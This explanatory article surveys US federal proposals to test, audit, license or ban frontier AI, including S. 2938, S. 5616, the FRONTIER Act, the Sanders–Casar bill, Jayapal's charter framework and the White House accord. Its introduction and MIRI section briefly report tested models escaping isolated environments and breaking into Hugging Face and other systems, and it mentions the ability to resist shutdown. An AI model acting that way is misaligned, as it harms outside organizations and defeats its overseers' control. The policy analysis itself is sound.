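# US federal bills to test, license or limit advanced AI

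## What would these bills regulate, and how does a bill become law?

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have drafted bills on the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some would make developers submit their systems to government tests. Others would bring in outside auditors, require a government license or halt some kinds of development, and a few target the data centers where the systems are trained. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress, the 119th, has not passed will lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027.

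Sponsors often cite several incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems during tests (MeriTalk, 2026). In September, ten House members from both parties cited such escapes in urging House leaders to speed up the pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov.

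### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. A program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays is not a frontier model, however good it is. Each bill defines the term differently. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training has taken more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

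That figure is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform while training the model. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its output and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. For the usual designs, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take nearly four months to train this model.

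A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators like it because a developer can calculate the number before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. The FRONTIER Act uses compute as a proxy for catastrophic risk, which it defines as involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The Act directs a Commerce Department official to set the threshold so that it covers the models that carry such a risk and excludes the others, though the official may only raise the number. It also counts fine-tuning and other substantial training that a developer adds to an existing model, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

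The same number appears in the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a testing bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Secretary of Energy could propose replacing the bill's definition, but Congress would have to approve the change, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

Other drafters define a system by what it can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed in September 2026, includes a list of abilities in its definition. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among them the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.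 This kind of definition is closer to the actual worry, but somebody has to establish whether a system has the ability, and by then the developer may already have built it.

### Four kinds of requirement

The lightest of the four is an evaluation mandate, a legal duty to submit a model to testing. The developer may still train and release the model whatever the results, unless the law also makes release depend on them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. A commentator in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concedes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but argues that a duty to supply information, backed by a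 penalty, is already regulation in practice and is certain to grow into open regulation.

Under an outside audit requirement, a developer may still train and release models without first asking the government, provided that it gives a private auditor access and meets whatever safety duties the auditor is there to check. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that they do. For the very largest companies, the bill adds a review by an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to audit frontier developers' safeguards. The AI companies themselves would not need a license.

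A license in the stricter sense is permission that the developer itself must hold before it may train or release a covered model. Models too small for the rule to cover need no license. An audit law lets a company go ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it, whereas a licensing law makes it wait for approval from an official, who can refuse permission or later revoke it.

The strictest measures are a moratorium, which legally halts an activity until a stated condition is met, and a ban, which has no end date. Under either one, developers may still work on systems outside the forbidden category. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and place a moratorium on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

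Most bills straddle these categories. The FRONTIER Act is mainly an audit bill, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a particular model if the Secretary finds that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (bill text as quoted by Crowell & Moring). If the Sanders–Casar pause ever ended, the model reviews that followed might amount to licensing, depending on how the new agency set them up. A bill's strictness is also a poor guide to how many companies it would affect. Requiring three companies to get a license, for example, could disrupt the industry less than requiring three hundred to take a test.

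### From a framework to a law

News reports tend to call any proposal a bill, even one with no legal text yet. A framework is a list of principles. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released one in July 2026 that includes a proposal for a SAFE AI Act. Under that act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency, would lead a process for testing and verifying models. A discussion draft is written as legislation, but lawmakers have only circulated it for comment and have not filed it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft in June 2026 that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily displace certain state laws.

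A proposal becomes a bill when a member of Congress formally introduces it. It then gets a number, which starts with H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate. (A print of the FRONTIER Act dated July 22, 2026 has a blank where the number goes.) The chamber then refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject. Hawley introduced the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day.

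Most bills never leave committee. The chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides which ones the committee considers. The committee may hold a hearing, where members question witnesses, and then a markup, where they propose and vote on amendments, then decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A successful markup is a much better sign that a bill will advance than a hearing, which doesn't commit members to act. Even then, party leaders control what reaches the floor and can leave the bill waiting until it expires.

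A simple majority normally passes a bill in the House. A simple majority is enough in the Senate too, but only once debate has ended, and senators who oppose a bill can refuse to let it end. Closing debate over their objection, known as cloture, takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a bill with 55 firm supporters can fail without the Senate ever voting on the bill itself. A bill can reach 60 votes when both parties support it. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill on federal permits that also deals with the effect of data centers on electricity costs. Crowell & Moring notes that the bill still faced amendments and a vote on final passage.

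The other chamber must then pass the same text. If it passes a different version, the two chambers have to settle the differences and vote again. Sponsors often save time by filing a companion bill, an identical or nearly identical text, in the second chamber so that committees in both can work at once. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in both chambers. A companion bill improves the chances of a hearing in at least one chamber, but it does not reduce the number of votes needed for the bill to become law.

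When both chambers have agreed on a bill, it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has adjourned and cannot receive it back, in which case it dies. That last rule matters mostly for bills that pass late in a Congress.

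Bills most often end by expiring when a Congress does. After January 3, 2027, a sponsor who wants to continue with an unpassed bill must reintroduce it in the 120th Congress, where it gets a new number and starts again from referral. Democrats will then control both chambers and the committee chairs, while Donald Trump keeps the veto. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for legislation on frontier model safety and thinks there is enough interest in both parties for some of it to pass, but calls the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. The AI measure it thinks might advance in the remaining weeks of the old Congress is a restriction on chip exports.

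Congress also has to decide how any federal law on advanced AI would affect state laws. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Floor preemption lets states keep rules stricter than the federal ones, while ceiling preemption overrides those stricter rules. California and New York already have laws on frontier models, so a federal law that set a ceiling could leave developers in those states with fewer duties than they have now.

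### What binds developers now

As of early December 2026, no federal statute required a developer to test a model before releasing it. Companies instead had voluntary arrangements with the executive branch. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

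A month later, on June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process and a voluntary framework. The classified process would measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". This definition doesn't depend on training compute. Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether its model counts, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose together which partners get early access.

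The 30 days were a compromise. An earlier draft, from May, had allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order also has a clause relevant to the bills in Congress, under which nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause reflects the White House's position in June, but Congress could still create such a requirement by statute.

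Outsiders have had trouble judging how the process works because the administration kept the resulting framework private. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the White House had called in the leading companies to clear up the confusion, and that it was still unclear whether developers could submit open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

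The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting and did not sign, as the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported, although Microsoft was one of the three companies in the May testing agreements. The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of control:

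- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

On paper, the pact comes fairly close to the audit approach in the FRONTIER Act, but the two differ in what happens to a company that ignores them. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball finds no enforcement mechanism in the announcement ("morally binding" was Trump's own description) and calls the pact a stopgap for federal legislation, which the president opposed and on which Congress was at an impasse. The pact may still have some legal weight. Arnold & Porter warns in *What’s In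 A Name?* (2026) that a signatory that breaks its word could face a suit for deceptive practices, or action by the securities regulator if a public company has misled its investors. The signatories themselves wrote that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Despite its name, the accord is about frontier AI in general. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and for now the two terms have the same legal meaning. The "artificial superintelligence" that Sanders and Casar want to ban is a much narrower category.

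The administration has since set deadlines under the accord. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the six companies on December 3. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date too. The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company would not break federal law by missing a deadline.

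## Which proposals would require a license to build or release advanced AI?

Three proposals since 2023 would clearly require companies to hold a license, but no introduced bill has included those requirements. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework in 2023, a group led by Senator Mitt Romney published one in 2024, and Representative Pramila Jayapal published one in 2026. When Romney's group turned its framework into a bill, it replaced the license with a power to veto a model's release. A bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would have let companies certify themselves. The Sanders–Casar bill might lead to a form of federal approval, but only after a pause.

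| Proposal | Stage | Whom it covers | What has to happen before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley, September 2023 | Framework | Developers of general-purpose models like GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses | Developer obtains a license |
| Thune–Klobuchar, November 2023 | Bill | Organizations using AI in policing, critical infrastructure or biometric identification | Organization assesses its own system |
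| Romney group, April 2024 | Framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developer obtains a license |
| Romney group, December 2024 | Bill | Largely the same models | Developer tests the model and notifies an office, which can prohibit release |
| Jayapal, October 2026 | Framework | Every AI company | Company holds a charter; high-risk systems also need approval |

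### Altman's testimony and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an early call for licensing when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some level of capability, AIwire (2023) reported. Under that wording, a company might have needed permission to train such a model as well as to release it.

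Senators from both parties liked the idea of a new agency. The law firm Pillsbury named Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the idea's supporters. Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The article called the licensing plan unready.

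By 2026 OpenAI had signed the much less strict White House accord, which has no licensing step. OpenAI could still support licensing, but Altman's 2023 testimony is weak evidence that it would back any of the proposals described here.

Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework on September 8, 2023. It first proposes a licensing system administered by an independent oversight body. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Facial recognition systems can be small and cheap to train, so the requirement would apply to many companies besides frontier developers.

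To get a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants and would monitor AI's economic effects, including on employment. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. The body's staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture, in which officials who come from an industry, or hope to work there next, start to serve it.

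This is mostly about how a company runs itself rather than what a given model can do. The framework sets no level of danger at which the body must refuse a license, no deadline for a decision and no specific penalty for operating without one. It also uses the terms registration and licensing interchangeably, although registering can be as simple as filling in a form. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the licensing proposal, took it to mean that companies would have to apply and could not proceed automatically. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that Congress would have to settle definitions before anyone could license these firms.

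The other four planks cover much of the rest of AI policy:

- **Liability.** People could sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. Companies could not invoke Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.
- **National security.** The government would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries.
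- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would keep a public database that includes serious incidents.
- **Consumers and children.** Companies would have to tell people when AI makes a decision about them and offer human review. Generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Two years later, he and Hawley filed a bill on advanced AI that centers on testing.

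### The Romney group's license

On April 16, 2024, Romney, a Utah Republican, and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a letter proposing a much narrower framework to the four senators leading the chamber's work on AI (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). They were concerned that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They intended the framework to complement other proposals on fraud, bias and jobs.

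The framework would cover a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and it was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They described the covered models as future models, so GPT-4, the example in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, would not have needed a license.

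Oversight would begin with companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power, which would report big purchases and check who their customers are, especially foreign ones. A developer would then notify the government before starting a training run, build in safeguards and protect the model against theft. It would need a license only to release the model. The evaluators could consider only the safeguards against the four weapons risks, so they could not, for example, refuse a license because a model was biased.

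The license would come in tiers. An official could license a low-risk model for open-source release, but might license a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use.

The senators did not decide who would run the system. They suggested an interagency body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Their other options were the Commerce Department, the Energy Department (for its experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets) or a new agency.

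Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell were also planning a bill at the time to license the deployment of advanced models, according to a Politico report summarized in IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the Romney framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It wanted the framework to also cover AI systems that even well-meaning people cannot control. A check before release can help prevent misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model usually needs access to it first. But a model that escapes control might do damage earlier, inside the developer's own facilities. The OpenAI models in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face were still under test,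 so a license that applied only at release would not have stopped them.

### From a license to a veto

Romney's group, now with Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in the U.S. Senate on December 19, 2024. The sponsors said they had based it on their earlier framework (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The bill keeps the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations and adds radiological threats to the list of risks. It no longer uses the word "license" in the framework's sense, and it drops the tiers and the duty to notify the government before training.

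The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. An under secretary with national security experience would lead it, after confirmation by the Senate. Release would then work as follows:

1. The office designs an evaluation. It measures how much a model increases chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks compared with what a person could do without the model.
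2. The developer runs the evaluation itself and sends the office the results, along with written notice that it wants to deploy the model. FedScoop (2024) described this as a take-home test.
3. The office may open a review. If it does, it has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish, and it can demand more material from the developer.
4. If the office finds that the developer has not sufficiently reduced one of the listed risks to national security, it may prohibit deployment. It must notify the developer within five days of completing the review and explain the decision.
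5. The developer can submit new material for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Either one can take up to 90 days.

A licensing law keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, but S. 5616 doesn't require the office to review a model at all, and it expressly bans deployment only of models that the office has already prohibited. The bill doesn't explicitly require a developer to wait for the 90 days to pass, though the Secretary could set timelines by regulation. It also gives the office no procedure for recalling a model after release, for example if researchers discover a dangerous ability that the evaluation missed.

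Two definitions narrow the bill further. To "deploy" a model means to give access to it outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally indefinitely without this review, although it would still have to follow standards for cybersecurity and adversarial testing. The definition of a covered model looks like a drafting problem. The model must already be "accessible to users in the United States", but the review is supposed to take place before outsiders have access. A developer's lawyers could argue that an unreleased model isn't covered, which would defeat the bill's purpose.

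Data center owners would have to report only a facility's location and the owner's name, and only if the facility could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second for training covered models. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The threshold would exclude some facilities that could train a covered model. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example could do so in about four months, but they reach only a tenth of the threshold speed, so the building's owner would not have to report it.

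Cloud computing providers and sellers of advanced chips would have to collect foreign customers' names and information on who really owns each customer and where it will use the product. They would also have to report transactions that might threaten national security.

Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Any other violation, such as failing to run the evaluation or report a data center, could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

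The sponsors filed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended, too late for normal committee work. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the bill as defunct.

### Companies that certify themselves

Thune, a South Dakota Republican, wanted to avoid licensing from the start. In July 2023 he was circulating a discussion draft under which companies would test and certify their own systems. His spokesman argued that this would create fewer bottlenecks in the federal government and leave more room for innovation, according to Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023). IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, who had testified alongside Altman in May (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023), praised the effort.

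Thune and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act on November 15, 2023, with four cosponsors. MeriTalk reported in *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI* (2023) that they made the same case against licensing. The bill's full text is in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023).

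The bill classifies AI systems by their use. A "critical-impact" system makes or is meant to make significant decisions about criminal justice, running critical infrastructure or collecting biometric data without consent, in a way that poses a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. A "high-impact" system does the same for decisions about access to housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The main duties fall on the organization that uses the system. A frontier model in a general chatbot would belong to neither category, however capable, unless someone used it for one of these purposes. Most large websites would only have to tell users that they were showing them AI-generated content.

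The bill would require an organization with a critical-impact system to assess the system's risks at least 30 days before making it public, and to update the assessment every two years. The organization would have 90 days after finishing the assessment to report to the Commerce Department, so it could release the system 30 days after the assessment and file the report two months later. The bill expressly bars the Secretary of Commerce from blocking a release because of that report.

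The certification part would take longer to set up. Commerce would first form an advisory committee of up to 15 people and write a three-year plan. It would then issue standards for testing and verifying critical-impact systems, and each organization would certify that its own system complied. An organization could not certify a system if, using reasonable care, it should have known that the certificate was false or misleading. When Commerce learned of a violation, it would order the organization to fix it and could bring an enforcement action if the fix was inadequate.

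This approach suits harms that are limited and visible. If a hiring system discriminates, the employer can stop using it, and the applicants can be compensated. The approach works less well for a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, since the government may learn of the problem only after release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed changes that would have brought the bill closer to S. 5616. It wanted the bill to cover advanced general-purpose systems and let the Secretary keep an unacceptably risky system off the market. It also wanted fines to rise with a company's revenue.

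These details come from the bill as introduced. A Senate committee later replaced the entire text, as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) shows.

### A charter for every AI company

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released her National AI Charter Act framework on October 1, 2026. To do business in the United States, every AI company would need a charter, which is a license for the whole company. National banks already need a charter from a federal regulator, which keeps supervising them after they open. The framework combines that model with the testing that the government requires for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026).

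Jayapal's charter proposal has not yet been introduced as a bill. She and some news reports have called it one, but it was still a framework on November 28, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a hospital that adapts an existing model for its own patients would need a charter. The answer could greatly change the number of applicants.

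A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would be funded by charter fees and would also oversee compliance and testing. Charters would last ten years, after which companies would need approval again.

Approval by Congress is the most unusual part of the plan. The leading frontier developers are all worth far more than $1 billion, so each would need a vote by politicians instead of a decision by technical staff. If approval required an ordinary law, a company would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. A minority of senators could then keep a company out of business for reasons unrelated to safety. The same requirement might also make Congress reluctant to deny a charter renewal to a company that millions of customers relied on.

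The framework would also bar companies from owning both AI infrastructure, such as chips or cloud computing, and AI systems. Broadband Breakfast notes that Amazon, whose headquarters are in Jayapal's district, sells cloud computing and develops its own Nova models. On a plain reading, Amazon would have to give up one of these businesses. AI companies also couldn't take part in search or social media, or own businesses in retail, banking or pharmaceuticals. The framework doesn't explain how these rules would apply to particular corporate structures.

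Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Executives would certify the company's safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.

Jayapal's bill would also require testing of individual systems. A developer would have to demonstrate a high-risk system's safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before releasing it. This goes further than the testing in S. 5616, because the government would control where the testing takes place. Her office also promised round-the-clock federal oversight and a "government-controlled kill switch" that would let officials shut a system down in an emergency, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. A company that committed serious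 violations could lose its charter and with it the right to operate.

Jayapal's framework would leave existing federal, state and local laws in force, so a charter would not protect a company from stricter state rules. The framework would also go well beyond safety by banning surveillance-based business models and using money from large technology companies to fund payments to all Americans.

### Why check before release?

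The main argument for licensing is that some harm cannot be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies if the model turns out to help with biological weapons. Even a model available only through a company's servers could do lasting damage before the company switched it off. Jayapal adds that AI harm can spread too fast for enforcement to catch up and that fines don't repair it.

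The usual alternative to licensing is to hold companies liable for the damage they cause. This often works, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful. But it cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit weakens once the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. A catastrophe that killed thousands of people could easily cause that much damage.

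A simple calculation helps to show where people disagree. Let C be the cost of checking one model, including the delay to its benefits. Let p be the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe if released, H the damage from that catastrophe, and q the chance that the check catches a dangerous model. Checking is worthwhile when

p × q × H > C.

Suppose a 90-day delay costs $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The check then breaks even if one model in 500 is dangerous and the government catches half of the dangerous ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many models are dangerous. Supporters of licensing tend to think that a catastrophe would do enormous harm and that the share of dangerous models is rising as models improve. Skeptics doubt that the government can catch enough dangerous models to be useful, or think that delay costs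 much more than it appears to because slower progress also delays medicines and other benefits.

This argument works best for a small number of very capable models. It doesn't justify licensing every AI company, since most AI products cannot cause damage on that scale. Jayapal's case rests partly on other grounds. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission who supports the framework, compares AI companies with banks and drug makers, which must already meet public terms before they do business. Jayapal's op-ed, The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), begins with a 19-year-old who, by her account, died after ChatGPT gave him false medical information about drugs. A death like this is irreversible too, but product liability and rules for consumer chatbots are less burdensome responses than requiring a charter for every AI company.

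### Would a license protect the incumbents?

Critics pointed out early on that Altman was asking for rules his own company could afford. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) described a familiar pattern in which technology executives avoid opposing regulation openly and promote the version they prefer. A license requires lawyers, documentation and months of waiting whatever the company's size, and OpenAI can absorb these more easily than a company with twenty employees. Altman, however, argued that licensing could level the playing field.

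The usual reply to this objection is to exempt small developers. The Romney group told its colleagues that new requirements must not keep new entrants out, and its threshold largely prevents that, since a company that can run ten thousand advanced chips for four months can probably also pay for a compliance team. The reply is weaker for Jayapal's framework, under which even a small AI company would need a charter and pay fees, though her separation rules would also break up some of the largest incumbents. The objection therefore applies mainly to broad licenses. Altman's possible motives don't settle the question for either kind of license, since a rule can benefit OpenAI and still prevent a disaster.

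Developers of open-weight models release weights so that others can study and modify them. They object that a regulator worried about irreversible harm has the strongest reason to refuse these releases. In 2023, open-source developers and researchers also feared that they couldn't afford to comply with a certification system, Axios reported. The Romney framework partly addresses these concerns by allowing open release of low-risk models, but the most capable models might never qualify.

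S. 5616 could also apply to people who build on open models, because it defines a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. Read literally, the bill would require a three-person startup that adapted and published an open-weight frontier model to run the government's evaluation and notify the office, even if the startup had used very little computing power itself. Congress could exempt minor modifications, but fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so a blanket exemption would allow some models to be released without safeguards or review.

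It is harder to say whether the government has the expertise to judge these models. Drug regulators can rely on clinical trials, a method that took decades to develop. Tests for dangerous AI abilities are much newer, and a model may fail a test because the testers asked the wrong questions. The government also competes for specialists with companies that pay far more.

S. 5616 would let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and set their pay itself. The office would also borrow at least one employee from each of eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the nuclear weapons agency, and would need experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill authorizes $50 million for this work. That could pay for a small, capable team, but probably not for one that independently repeats every developer's tests. This helps explain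 why developers would run the evaluation themselves.

Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that the expertise won't develop until somebody has the job of building it. An office that reviewed every frontier model would learn from each one and could demand evidence that outside researchers never get, but its first decisions would still rest on uncertain tests. That uncertainty would count against the developer under a license, because the developer has to persuade an official that the model is safe enough, whereas S. 5616 lets the model go ahead unless the office finds that it poses a serious risk.

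## What would the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill require?

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S. 2938, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not release its model, but one that took part could release even a model that did badly in the tests. The bill would give the government less power over a model's release than the licensing Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for in their 2023 framework, or even the veto in S. 5616.

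The sponsors want the tests mainly as evidence for later laws. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by his office, Senator Josh Hawley argued that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal accused companies of rushing out unsafe products with little testing, and wanted a federal body to watch for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties. A year later, while pressing for a vote, the two senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

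### Which models and developers would it cover?

As introduced in the Senate, the bill would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which goes through the same steps as a bill.

This procedure would probably be slow to adjust the threshold, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests that it would keep the threshold in line with technical progress. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, the Secretary would need approval from both chambers and the president to cover those models, and Congress could make the same change by passing an ordinary law.

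A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. This definition covers more than the few companies that train frontier models. A company that bought a model from its creator would be a developer. A startup that fine-tuned an open-weight model might be one too, because the bill doesn't define a substantial modification. The bill doesn't exempt foreign companies, but it provides no way to collect a fine from one that has no American assets.

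A company also counts as a developer if it takes steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could arguably request information during training. But the company would not have to announce the run, and the Secretary would need to know about it to ask. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post that strongly supports the bill, calls this a missed opportunity. The post favors requiring disclosure before training begins and before a company uses a model internally.

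### Taking part is enough

Developers would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the Secretary any materials necessary to run it. The Secretary could request the model's code, weights, training data and interface software, as well as details of its design and training.

No one may deploy a covered system unless they are complying with those duties. The bill sets no passing score or safety standard, and the Secretary never decides whether a particular model may go on sale. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and would develop recommendations for containing them. The developer would have no express duty to follow the recommendations or to wait for the report before releasing the model.

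Much of the press described the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not go on the market until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that the fine was for operating without government clearance. The bill does not set such criteria or require clearance. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) said developers would submit information for "testing and approval before deployment", and Biometric Update wrote of "pre-market approvals". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) was closer to the text, reporting that developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements.

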